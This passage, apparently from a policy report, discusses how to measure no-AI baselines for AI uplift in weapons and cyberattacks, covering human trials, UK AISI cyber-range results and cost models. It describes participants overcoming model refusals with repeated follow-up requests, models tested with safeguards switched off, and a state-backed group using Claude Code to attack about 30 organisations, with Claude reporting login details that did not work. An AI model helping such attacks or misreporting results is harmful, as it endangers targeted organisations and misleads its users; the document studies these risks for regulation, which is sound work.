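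On one long virology problem, AI users scored slightly lower than the control group (53.4% against 58.2%). The researchers had given all the novices the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this made the problem a test of reading rather than of finding information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is weak evidence of the model's abilities, but it shows how much a baseline can depend on one document.

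### Later trials with stronger models

AI models improved considerably after the summer of 2025. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview included two newer trials that measured planning. In one, people wrote a virology protocol, and in the other, they worked on a catastrophic biological scenario.

*Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party wiki page, reports an average of 11.6 critical failures in the virology protocols of the control group, who had only the internet. The average was 6.5 for people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for people with Mythos Preview. The last figure is 63% lower than the control group's, but even a plan with four critical failures might not work. *RSP Evaluations*, another unofficial summary, gives the control group an average score of 0.27 out of 1. The highest average, 0.68, is labeled "agentic Mythos Preview", which may mean that the model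 did much of the work itself.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. A trial with novices can't provide the baseline for these skilled, well-funded groups.

### The Threshold Exceedance trial

In July 2026, the Threshold Exceedance researchers published a trial that tested all four CBRN domains separately. They collected plans from 527 volunteers, using the entry requirements and scenarios described earlier. In each domain, one group planned with a search engine and another with an unreleased AI model. A third group wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The first session lasted six hours and the second four.

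The study had 67 expert graders. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime graded each plan, and others joined when the first graders disagreed strongly. Staff deleted remarks such as "the LLM told me", which would have revealed that the plan's author had used AI.

In the revision test, no group revised its plans without the model. People usually improve their work when given four more hours, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with AI. The rule that material uplift must also appear in plans written from scratch partly addresses this weakness.

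| Domain | Sampled cases with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery with the model | Threshold from past cases | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

For chemical, biological and radiological threats, "delivery" means releasing the weapon as intended, while for nuclear threats it means delivering smuggled material. The estimate is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the specialists in terrorism and crime.

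The clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans written from scratch. The researchers don't know why they confirmed an increase only in the radiological scenario, and they list finding out as a high priority. One possible explanation is that an increase had to be at least a tenth of the scale to count, which is easier to reach where plans already have a reasonable chance of success. Radiological plans may have had such a chance because their scenario, unlike the chemical and biological ones, had no separate weaponisation stage.

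Another possibility is that the model's safety training covered radiological questions less thoroughly than biological ones. The developers later added training examples to address the problem and updated the model's content filter, and a follow-up test no longer found material uplift. This result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since extra safety training could suppress the uplift whatever its cause. The follow-up does show that the trial's result applied only to the version tested and was out of date once the developers changed the model.

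For chemical threats, revising a plan with the model improved some practical aspects of the plan, but the researchers found no improvement in its science. In at least one domain, the changes in revised plans and in new plans were both significant but in opposite directions, so a study with only one kind of plan could have reached the wrong conclusion.

The paper mainly reports the differences between groups and doesn't give the control groups' average scores, so a regulator can't take a baseline from it. Radiological plans made with AI had an estimated 23% chance of delivery, above the 7% threshold, but plans made with a search engine may also have exceeded 7%.

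### Why the baselines differ so much

The next table shows the control-group results that other trials do report, with the lowest first.

| Task | Study | Control group | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Questions about human pathogens | Zhang and colleagues | 10.4% | 41.3% |
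| A biology programming task | Zhang and colleagues | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Virology protocol | *RSP Evaluations*, summarising Anthropic | 27% | Up to 68% |
| Growing cells | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Virology problem with the key paper supplied | Zhang and colleagues | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The laboratory percentages are shares of people who finished, while the others are average scores. A person who gets 27% of the marks for a protocol hasn't done 27% of the work towards a virus, and the protocol may be useless.

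Even within one trial, the baseline depends on the task. The same control group had a success rate of 55% at growing cells and 12% at producing a virus. Using cell growth instead of virus production to represent biological skill would make the baseline nearly five times as high.

The baseline also depends on who the participants are. On the virology questions, novices with the internet scored 5.1%, experts without AI scored 22.2%, and novices with AI scored 27.7%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

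A trial's deadline can change both the baseline and the measured uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, half of the AI group had grown cells successfully by about day 31, and half of the control group by about day 45. If the trial had ended after five weeks, more than half of the AI group would have succeeded, but fewer than half of the control group. With several more months, the control group might have caught up.

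Grading can make a task look harder than it is. People got marks on a virology question only if they identified every correct statement in a list. Someone who guesses at random on four true-or-false statements gets them all right 1 time in 16, or about 6%, so on a short list the novices' 5.1% would be no better than guessing. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success on one task to a fifth of the original figure, because they had learned that the supplies they provided made the original target unrealistic. They made the change before they knew which volunteers had used AI. The correction was reasonable, but the 11.8% baseline for that task depends on it.

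Pay may also affect effort. Hong and colleagues paid an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, while most people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were not offered a bonus. That removed a motive for cheating, but perhaps also one for persisting with a hard question.

### From a written plan to a working result

AI more than tripled accuracy in the computer trial but had no significant effect on completion in the laboratory trial. Both trials used AI models of the same generation and people with little biology experience, so model quality can't explain the difference. METR (2026), an AI testing organisation with a researcher on the laboratory trial, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong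 before asking the model how to fix it.

Hands-on skill is part of the reason. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

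But tacit skill doesn't explain all of the gap. The largest improvement was in growing cells, which relies heavily on steady hands and a trained eye. The AI group did slightly worse than the control group at assembling DNA, which required participants to analyze genetic sequences carefully and choose the right materials. The models often made mistakes in both steps. AI users first requested materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

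This matters for predicting how much newer models will help novices. More accurate answers would help little if physical skill were the only obstacle, but if wrong answers were a large part of it, they could raise the success rate even among novices who were no more skilled. The 2025 trial can't show how large that increase would be, and neither can the trials of Mythos Preview, because they tested only written work.

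How people use the models matters too. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. In the computer tests, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. People might learn to use the models better, but heavier use alone doesn't seem to help, since laboratory volunteers who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

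Other laboratory evidence is limited. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees who had never done laboratory biology, five with AI and five without, to get harmless bacteria to make a test protein. The AI group tended to do better, but the pilot was too small to establish a difference. The pilot's report, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, uses "real uplift" only for cases where AI raises a beginner's practical skill enough to perform a complex task competently. Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

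An official could combine the two kinds of trial by asking volunteers to write a plan and then carry out a harmless version of it. The control group would provide two baselines: the share of volunteers whose plans experts considered workable, and the share of those volunteers who then succeeded. If the second share were small, a large improvement in written plans would add few real successes. An official could not measure the second share by testing plans and laboratory tasks on different people.

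### Secrecy and the nuclear baseline

Nuclear baselines are the hardest to measure openly because graders need the correct answers, and governments keep many of them secret. Physicists without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a novice's weapon design would work, while those with one may know but can't publicly explain their grades, because confirming that part of a design is right could help someone build it.

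In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Officials have long interpreted it as covering ideas people develop without access to government secrets. A university that recruited students and gave them only public sources could therefore end up with documents it was not allowed to keep. In practice, government staff with clearances do the work, mainly at the Department of Energy, its weapons laboratories and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which has tested Anthropic's models.

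Secrecy has limited this kind of evidence since the 1960s. The US government released the report on the Nth Country Experiment only decades later, with large parts removed. Outside researchers can read that the design was credible, but they can't assess it themselves or repeat the test with a modern control group.

Threshold Exceedance avoided the problem by testing plans to acquire and smuggle nuclear material, which specialists in organised crime can grade without knowing how a warhead works. The finding of no material uplift therefore applies to acquisition and smuggling, and does not show whether the model could help someone design a weapon.

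Even their public benchmark for smuggling is uncertain. The researchers found 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials. Authorities had recovered the material in 19 of them, leaving 4 apparent successes, or about 17%. But smugglers who were never discovered wouldn't appear in the data, so the true rate could be higher. The figure also comes from people who had already obtained the material, whereas the volunteers had to plan how to obtain it.

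A regulator could publish a baseline for smuggling and ask the Department of Energy to measure the weapon-design baseline in secret. Graders with security clearances would hold the tasks and answers, and the public would see the volunteers' training, the time allowed, and whether the model exceeded the limit. Most outside scientists still couldn't check the grading, so a second cleared laboratory would have to grade a sample of the same work independently.

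## Setting a baseline for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are much easier to study in the open than nuclear weapons. Criminals break into computers every day, and researchers can build a harmless copy of a company's network and attack it as often as they like. An official setting a cyber baseline would therefore have plenty of data, but would face two complications that matter less for weapons.

Capable hacking tools are already public. An amateur can download a program that exploits a known software flaw and run it without understanding how it works. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that most automated hacking tools have needed little computing power, so they cost almost nothing to use. The comparison person in S. 5616 may use all of these tools, so the baseline for a common attack on a poorly maintained computer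 could be high even for a beginner.

Defenders can also change the baseline overnight. Growing cells in a laboratory is about as hard one week as the next, but a software company can issue a patch (an update that repairs a flaw) so that an attack that worked on Monday fails on Tuesday. A cyber baseline therefore applies to a particular target on a particular date.

### Time, success and attack rates

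An official could measure the baseline by the time and money a skilled person needs to carry out an attack. This measure can show that AI helps attackers even when their success rate stays the same. But it leaves out anyone who would fail no matter how much time they had.

The success rate of people with ordinary tools is closer to the bill's "ability of a person", but it is usually measured on artificial targets that no one is defending.

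The rate of real attacks reflects actual defences and motives, but SaferAI's researchers found that attack records leave out most failed attacks. The records also no longer describe a world without AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, and a count that includes these can't serve as a no-AI baseline.

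The number of successful attacks can also stay the same while the threat grows. If 1,000 attempts succeed 5% of the time, there are 50 successful attacks. If attackers make 2,000 attempts the next year and better defences halve the success rate, there are still 50. An official who looked only at this number would miss both changes.

### Where AI cuts the cost of an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, which treats AI as a threat mainly because it could make attacks cheaper. The researchers propose tracking the cost of carrying out a basket of typical attacks, which they compare to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

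They chose a basket of seven types of attack after examining more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. They divided each attack into seven stages, identified the stages that require the most resources from attackers, and chose tests of the skills those stages require. An evaluator can then check whether a model reduces the resources an attacker needs for those stages.

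The no-AI baseline came from a survey of ten security experts at Google. They considered 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. For each stage of an attack, they estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat the attackers' work without AI, and any other expenses. The researchers priced the expert's time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a "bottleneck" if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

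| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software and other tools | 36% | 9 |
| Researching the target | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling the computers remotely | 6% | 3 |
| Installing software on the target | 3% | 2 |

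When AI makes one stage of an attack cheaper, the saving on the whole attack is that stage's share of the total cost multiplied by the percentage reduction at that stage. Preparing tools accounts for 36% of the cost of an average attack, so if AI halves that cost, the attack becomes 18% cheaper. If AI halves the cost of installation, the attack becomes less than 2% cheaper, so a model could score very well on a test of installation and barely reduce the cost of an attack.

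These figures are estimates, and for six of the attacks only one expert made the original estimate, which a second expert then reviewed. The experts also received detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, while the attackers had to find their route themselves, which probably took longer than repeating it would. A single attack can also change an average greatly. The final stage cost $525,000 on average with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign in the sample, and $16,500 without it.

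The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, and it solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hardest. They judged that AI at that time mainly made attackers faster and let them do more. But a solved challenge doesn't show how many hours a real attacker would save, so an evaluator still needs to know how long people take to do the same work.

### Estimated hours and measured hours

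The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has collected some of those times. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete with a given reliability. For example, about 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

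AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. These times are least certain for the longest tasks, where they matter most for judging new models. AISI estimated that only six tasks would take experts eight hours or more, and it had few measured times for them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use these tasks to find the model's limit.

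Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people carry over into any forecast based on them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. If its estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, a model would appear one doubling, or 4.7 months, more advanced than it is. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which involved ten security professionals and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns how fast AI is improving, not how capable people are without it.

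AISI has also built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and tries to take it over completely, which takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

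The next table shows how models performed in 2026, when each could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

| Model | Reported in | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
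| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3 and planned to let anyone download it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, found it well behind the leading models. The leading American models by then averaged 28.5 steps, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

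Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6, so chance could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. A more basic problem for a regulator is that the table gives measured results for models but only an estimate of 20 hours for a person, which doesn't show what share of people would finish.

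In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

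The models had some advantages. AISI switched off their safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no staff to respond to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result isn't a measure of uplift.

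### A controlled trial of people with and without AI

The best evidence on uplift is a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and gave 157 people hacking challenges that formed three complete attacks of increasing difficulty. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Half could use leading AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control groups had no AI.

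On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. In groups of 40, for example, even a rise from 40% to 58% could easily be due to chance.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. Because the comparison covers only people who finished, it would understate the speed-up if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly.

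AI helped novices most at the beginning of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. A trial that tested only the difficult middle of an attack would miss this effect.

The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured the help available from a model with safeguards, while AISI's range tests measured what models could do without them. An official comparing the two could mistake the effect of safeguards for a difference between people and machines.

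Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a much larger contest with a clearer gap, a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. About 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose their own category, so the gap is weaker evidence of uplift than a similar gap in RAND's trial would have been.

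### When the person does very little

RAND's result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to two Anthropic models that were already publicly available, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The models worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets them run commands and correct their own mistakes. They solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program froze.

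One model used progress that an earlier model had left on a target, so not every success was independent. Still, the results differ sharply from those of the trial, in which people with chatbots almost always failed the harder challenges in up to eight hours.

Results like these make it harder to draw the comparison that S. 5616 needs, between people with and without the model. In the second RAND study, the person supplied a goal and occasionally restarted a program. The study therefore mostly measured the model, and its result depended very little on who the person was.

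If an agent succeeds 90% of the time regardless of who uses it, a novice with a 2% baseline gains 88 percentage points and an expert with an 80% baseline gains 10. Their uplift is very different, but with the agent they are equally dangerous, at least on that task. A regulator interested in the total threat would care more about the 90% success rate than about either increase.

A trial also counts successes per person, while a range test counts them per run, and one person can start many runs. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, five runs give its user an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Comparing a person's single attempt with the agent's 30% would therefore understate what the user can do. The runs may fail for the same reason, though, so the true figure could be lower.

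A documented case shows how little the bill's measure might capture. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* cites the campaign, GTG-1002, as an example of AI's value in a real operation. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The attackers broke into only a few of the organisations, and some of the login details Claude reported finding didn't work.

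Under S. 5616, the "person" in this case could be the whole group, since the bill's definition includes entities. A state-backed group could presumably already break into companies, so its ability might hardly have changed. But the group needed far less human labour, which a measure of ability alone would leave out.

An official could make the comparison fairer by giving attackers in both groups the same resources. Each might be a novice working alone, with one working day and $500. Novices without the model could spend the money on ordinary tools or advice, while those with it could pay for as many runs as the budget allowed. The result for each group would be the share of novices who succeeded by the end of the day, regardless of how much of the work the model had done.

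### From hours saved to cost per attempt

A budget also makes it possible to count the effect of cheaper attacks. Let *w* be the cost of an hour of skilled work, *h* the hours an attack normally takes, *s* the hours that AI saves and *m* the cost of running the AI:

*cost per attempt with AI = w × (h − s) + m*

Rodriguez and colleagues used a salary of $500,000, which is $250 an hour for a 2,000-hour working year. At that rate, the estimated 20 hours for The Last Ones would cost $5,000. If an AI model saved 18 of those hours and cost $500 to run, an attempt would cost $1,000, with half going to the two remaining hours of work and half to the model.

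The table shows what an attacker could do with $100,000, using invented success rates.

| | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | $5,000 | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| The model doubles the success rate | $5,000 | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| The model cuts the cost | $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| The model cuts the cost but works less often | $1,000 | 5% | 100 | 5 |

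Cutting the cost to a fifth produces more successful attacks than doubling the success rate. In the last row, the attacker has more than twice as many victims, even though a trial would show that the model reduced the success rate by 5 percentage points.

Lower costs can also make new targets worth attacking. If a successful attack on a small business brings in $20,000, an attempt with a 10% chance of success earns $2,000 on average. A criminal who spends $5,000 per attempt would lose money even if the success rate doubled. At $1,000 per attempt, the attack becomes profitable.

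Real attackers couldn't increase their attempts forever, because they might run out of suitable victims or attract the police. Many also earn much less than a Google engineer, so their attacks cost less to begin with and AI saves them less money. But computing costs are already low enough to matter. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra to solve the Zero Energy range and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At $250 an hour, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of an expert's time.

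### How defenders move the baseline

Fast patching can cancel part of this advantage. Suppose a company announces a flaw, attackers need 5 days to work out how to exploit it, and a typical victim takes 10 days to install the patch. Attackers then have 5 days to break in. If AI cuts their preparation to 1 day, they have 9 days, an increase of 4. If the victim installs the patch within 12 hours, attackers have no time to break in, with or without AI.

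Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice after the Zero Energy results. It urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take offline any old systems they can't maintain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If many organisations did so, the baseline would fall for reasons unrelated to any model.

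Defenders can also use AI, which tests of attackers alone leave out. But *Tipping the Scales* warns that the most powerful AI may be too expensive to use across everything a defender has to protect, while an attacker can pick one part. If a thorough check costs $168, a company with 1,000 systems would pay $168,000 to check them all, while an attacker could try one for $168.

Even targets described as "hardened", meaning their security has been strengthened, can differ greatly. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December, AISI found that the same model could take over Zero Energy, which was also meant to be hardened. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because Zero Energy had no human defenders and one of Windows's built-in protections was switched off. Touzet and colleagues warn that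 capability scores often miss details of the target, and here those details could determine whether a model appears to pass or fail.

A regulator would therefore have to specify the target as carefully as the person, including the date of its latest patches, its automatic protections and whether anyone is watching for intruders. Zero Energy used patches from before September 2026. If AISI keeps the range as it is, later models will face the same test, but the network will become less like a well-maintained one. If AISI updates it, a lower score could mean either a weaker model or a stronger defence. Running an older model on both versions would help show which, because any change in that model's score would come from the network.

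## Keeping a no-AI baseline valid as AI spreads

Researchers can reuse a simulated network unchanged, but they have to recruit new people for every control group, from a population that uses AI more each year. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure uplift against "conventional tools". That comparison worked well when the conventional tool was a search engine that returned a list of links, but many search engines now answer questions with AI.

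### How AI reaches the control group

The simplest way a no-AI baseline can fail is that volunteers in the control group cheat by using AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of trials that compare people with and without AI. One expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. Volunteers in an AI trial can use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that paying volunteers bonuses, so that they try as hard as a real attacker would, also gives them a reason to cheat.

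Hong and colleagues took more precautions than most in their laboratory trial with 153 novices. The two groups worked in separate rooms, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and were not allowed to study at home. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said afterwards that they had used AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since participants had to admit to breaking a rule.

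Participants who follow the no-AI rule can still come across AI output online. Researchers can block the AI summaries above search results, as Hong and colleagues did, but they can't reliably find every web page written with a chatbot. Blocking whole websites would also remove useful human writing and push the baseline below what a real attacker could manage.

S. 5616 doesn't settle whether pages written by a covered model belong in the baseline. People can read such a page without access to the model, so on a literal reading of the bill it counts as an ordinary public source. But the page might not exist without the model, and counting it in the baseline would hide part of the risk that covered models have added.

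Control participants can also get AI advice second-hand from people in the group using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising at the level where people influence one another. If students in a class share tips, researchers would assign whole classes to one group or the other. This makes the results less precise, because 150 students in ten classes provide less information than 150 people who have never met.

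### How contamination shrinks the uplift

Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task without AI and 15% succeed with it, so the true uplift is 10 percentage points. If 30% of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as anyone else, the control group's success rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%, and the apparent uplift falls to 7 points.

In general, if *c* is the share of the control group that uses AI, then:

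*apparent uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift*

| Share of controls using AI | Measured baseline | Apparent uplift | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 9.5 points | 2.7 |
| 30% | 8% | 7 points | 1.9 |
| 60% | 11% | 4 points | 1.4 |
| 90% | 14% | 1 point | 1.1 |

Contamination hardly matters at about 5%, the level that Hong and colleagues' volunteers admitted to. At 30%, a model that should fail a legal limit of 8 points would pass, because the control group's use of AI would shrink the measured difference. Researchers would also need about 320 people in each group, instead of about 140 without contamination, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

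An official who knew *c* could correct the apparent uplift by dividing it by 1 − *c*, which gives 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 points. But if 30% of the group cheated and only 10% admitted it, the corrected figure would be 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 7.8 points, and the model would still pass. The correction also assumes that people who cheat gain as much as people allowed to use AI, but someone who asks a chatbot only one question probably gains less.

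Removing the cheats from the results can make the baseline too low, because the most determined volunteers may be the ones who cheat, and some of them would have succeeded anyway. Paskov and colleagues report a gentler way to estimate *c*, which is to offer an amnesty after the trial so that people can confess without losing pay.

### People who refuse to work without AI

The best evidence on refusal comes from software development. METR had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI (METR, 2026). In August 2025, it began a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

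By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the results. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

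One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. Suppose a developer has four such tasks and six others that take 10 hours with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 140 hours to 68. If the developer holds back the four tasks, the experiment covers only the other six and finds that AI saves no time.

In METR's raw figures, the 10 developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

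METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, so that developers couldn't hold any back. They could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none, but METR expects that this would deter even more of the people who rely on AI. Other options need no control group, such as studying records of how developers use AI or testing what AI agents can do alone.

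In trials of weapons-related skills, researchers usually set the tasks and assign each person to one condition, so volunteers can't choose which tasks to leave out. But they can still refuse to join, and if those who would gain most from AI refuse, the trial will understate the uplift.

When people drop out after learning that they won't have AI, it is harder to predict whether the baseline will be too high or too low. Suppose 10 people in a control group of 100 would have succeeded, but 20 people drop out, including 2 of those 10. Counting the dropouts as failures gives a baseline of 8%, which is too low, while excluding them gives 8 of 80, or the correct 10%. But if none of the 20 would have succeeded, counting them as failures gives the correct 10%, and excluding them gives 12.5%, which is too high.

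This had not yet become a serious problem for novices in the summer of 2025. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 12 people in the control group and 13 in the AI group dropped out or missed too many sessions. These volunteers were new to laboratory work, so they had no habit of doing it with AI, whereas METR's developers were giving up a tool they used for their ordinary work. Future students may be used to doing laboratory work with AI, and so may be more reluctant to go without it.

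### Separating AI from other changes

Even an uncontaminated baseline can change, and the reason matters. AI may have become part of ordinary tools. Other technology may have improved, such as automated laboratories or cheaper gene synthesis. Or people's skills may have changed because they rely on AI.

A single new measurement mixes these effects, but an official could separate them by testing several control groups at once. Suppose the baseline was 5% in 2026 and the official tests three groups in 2030, with these invented results.

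| Tools allowed in 2030 | Success rate | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2026, without AI | 3% | Unaided skill has fallen by 2 points since 2026 |
| The tools of 2030, without AI | 7% | Better non-AI technology adds 4 points |
| The tools of 2030, with any AI on the market | 12% | AI adds 5 points |

If the official had tested only people with ordinary 2030 tools, the baseline would seem to have risen 7 points for no known reason.

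The loss of skill is the strangest of the three effects, because it can make a model look more dangerous without making its users more likely to succeed. If a new model gives its users a 15% chance of success, and unaided people with the tools of 2030 have a 7% chance, the model's uplift is 8 points. If people had kept their 2026 skills, their unaided success rate might have been 9%, and the uplift only 6 points.

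AI could equally raise people's unaided skill. Someone who has spent two years learning biology from a chatbot keeps that knowledge after researchers take the chatbot away. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That comparison describes reluctance and doesn't show that the developer had forgotten how to program. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger among potential attackers.

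The line between AI and other technology is also blurred. A company might use AI to design a better laboratory kit that then works without AI. An official would have to decide whether the kit counts as an AI effect or as ordinary progress. Developers would benefit if it counted as ordinary progress, because that would raise the baseline.

### Four ways to protect the baseline

Researchers can put the control group in a supervised room without internet access and give them a library of textbooks, papers and videos made without AI. This prevents nearly all contamination during sessions, but participants could still use AI at home, and supervision is expensive over eight weeks. The baseline may also be too low, because real attackers have the internet, and the result depends heavily on what the researchers put in the library. Hong and colleagues compromised by giving participants filtered internet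 access, which was more realistic but blocked only the AI tools the researchers knew about.

An official could reuse the results of an earlier control group and recruit only people who will work with the new model. This halves the number of volunteers needed and avoids asking anyone to give up AI. But the effects of any other change since the earlier trial then look like uplift from the new model, as they do with a baseline frozen at a past year.

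Kwa (2026) gives an example from AI research, using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming a line of code was as useful as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That assumption can't be confirmed from the old figures, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

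The archive for biological weapons also contains little useful data, because many earlier trials tested written plans and most of the laboratory trials were tiny. An official can't pool control groups that attempted different tasks. A small new control group wouldn't help much in checking whether an old baseline still holds. If the true rate were still the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues measured, a group of 20 would have no successes about a quarter of the time.

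Researchers could reconstruct the tools of a past year by giving volunteers saved copies of old web pages, along with the software and equipment of the time. The company policies that compare a model with the tools of 2021 or 2023 seem to require this. Paskov and colleagues report support for standard sets of control tools, which would at least let different laboratories use the same reconstruction.

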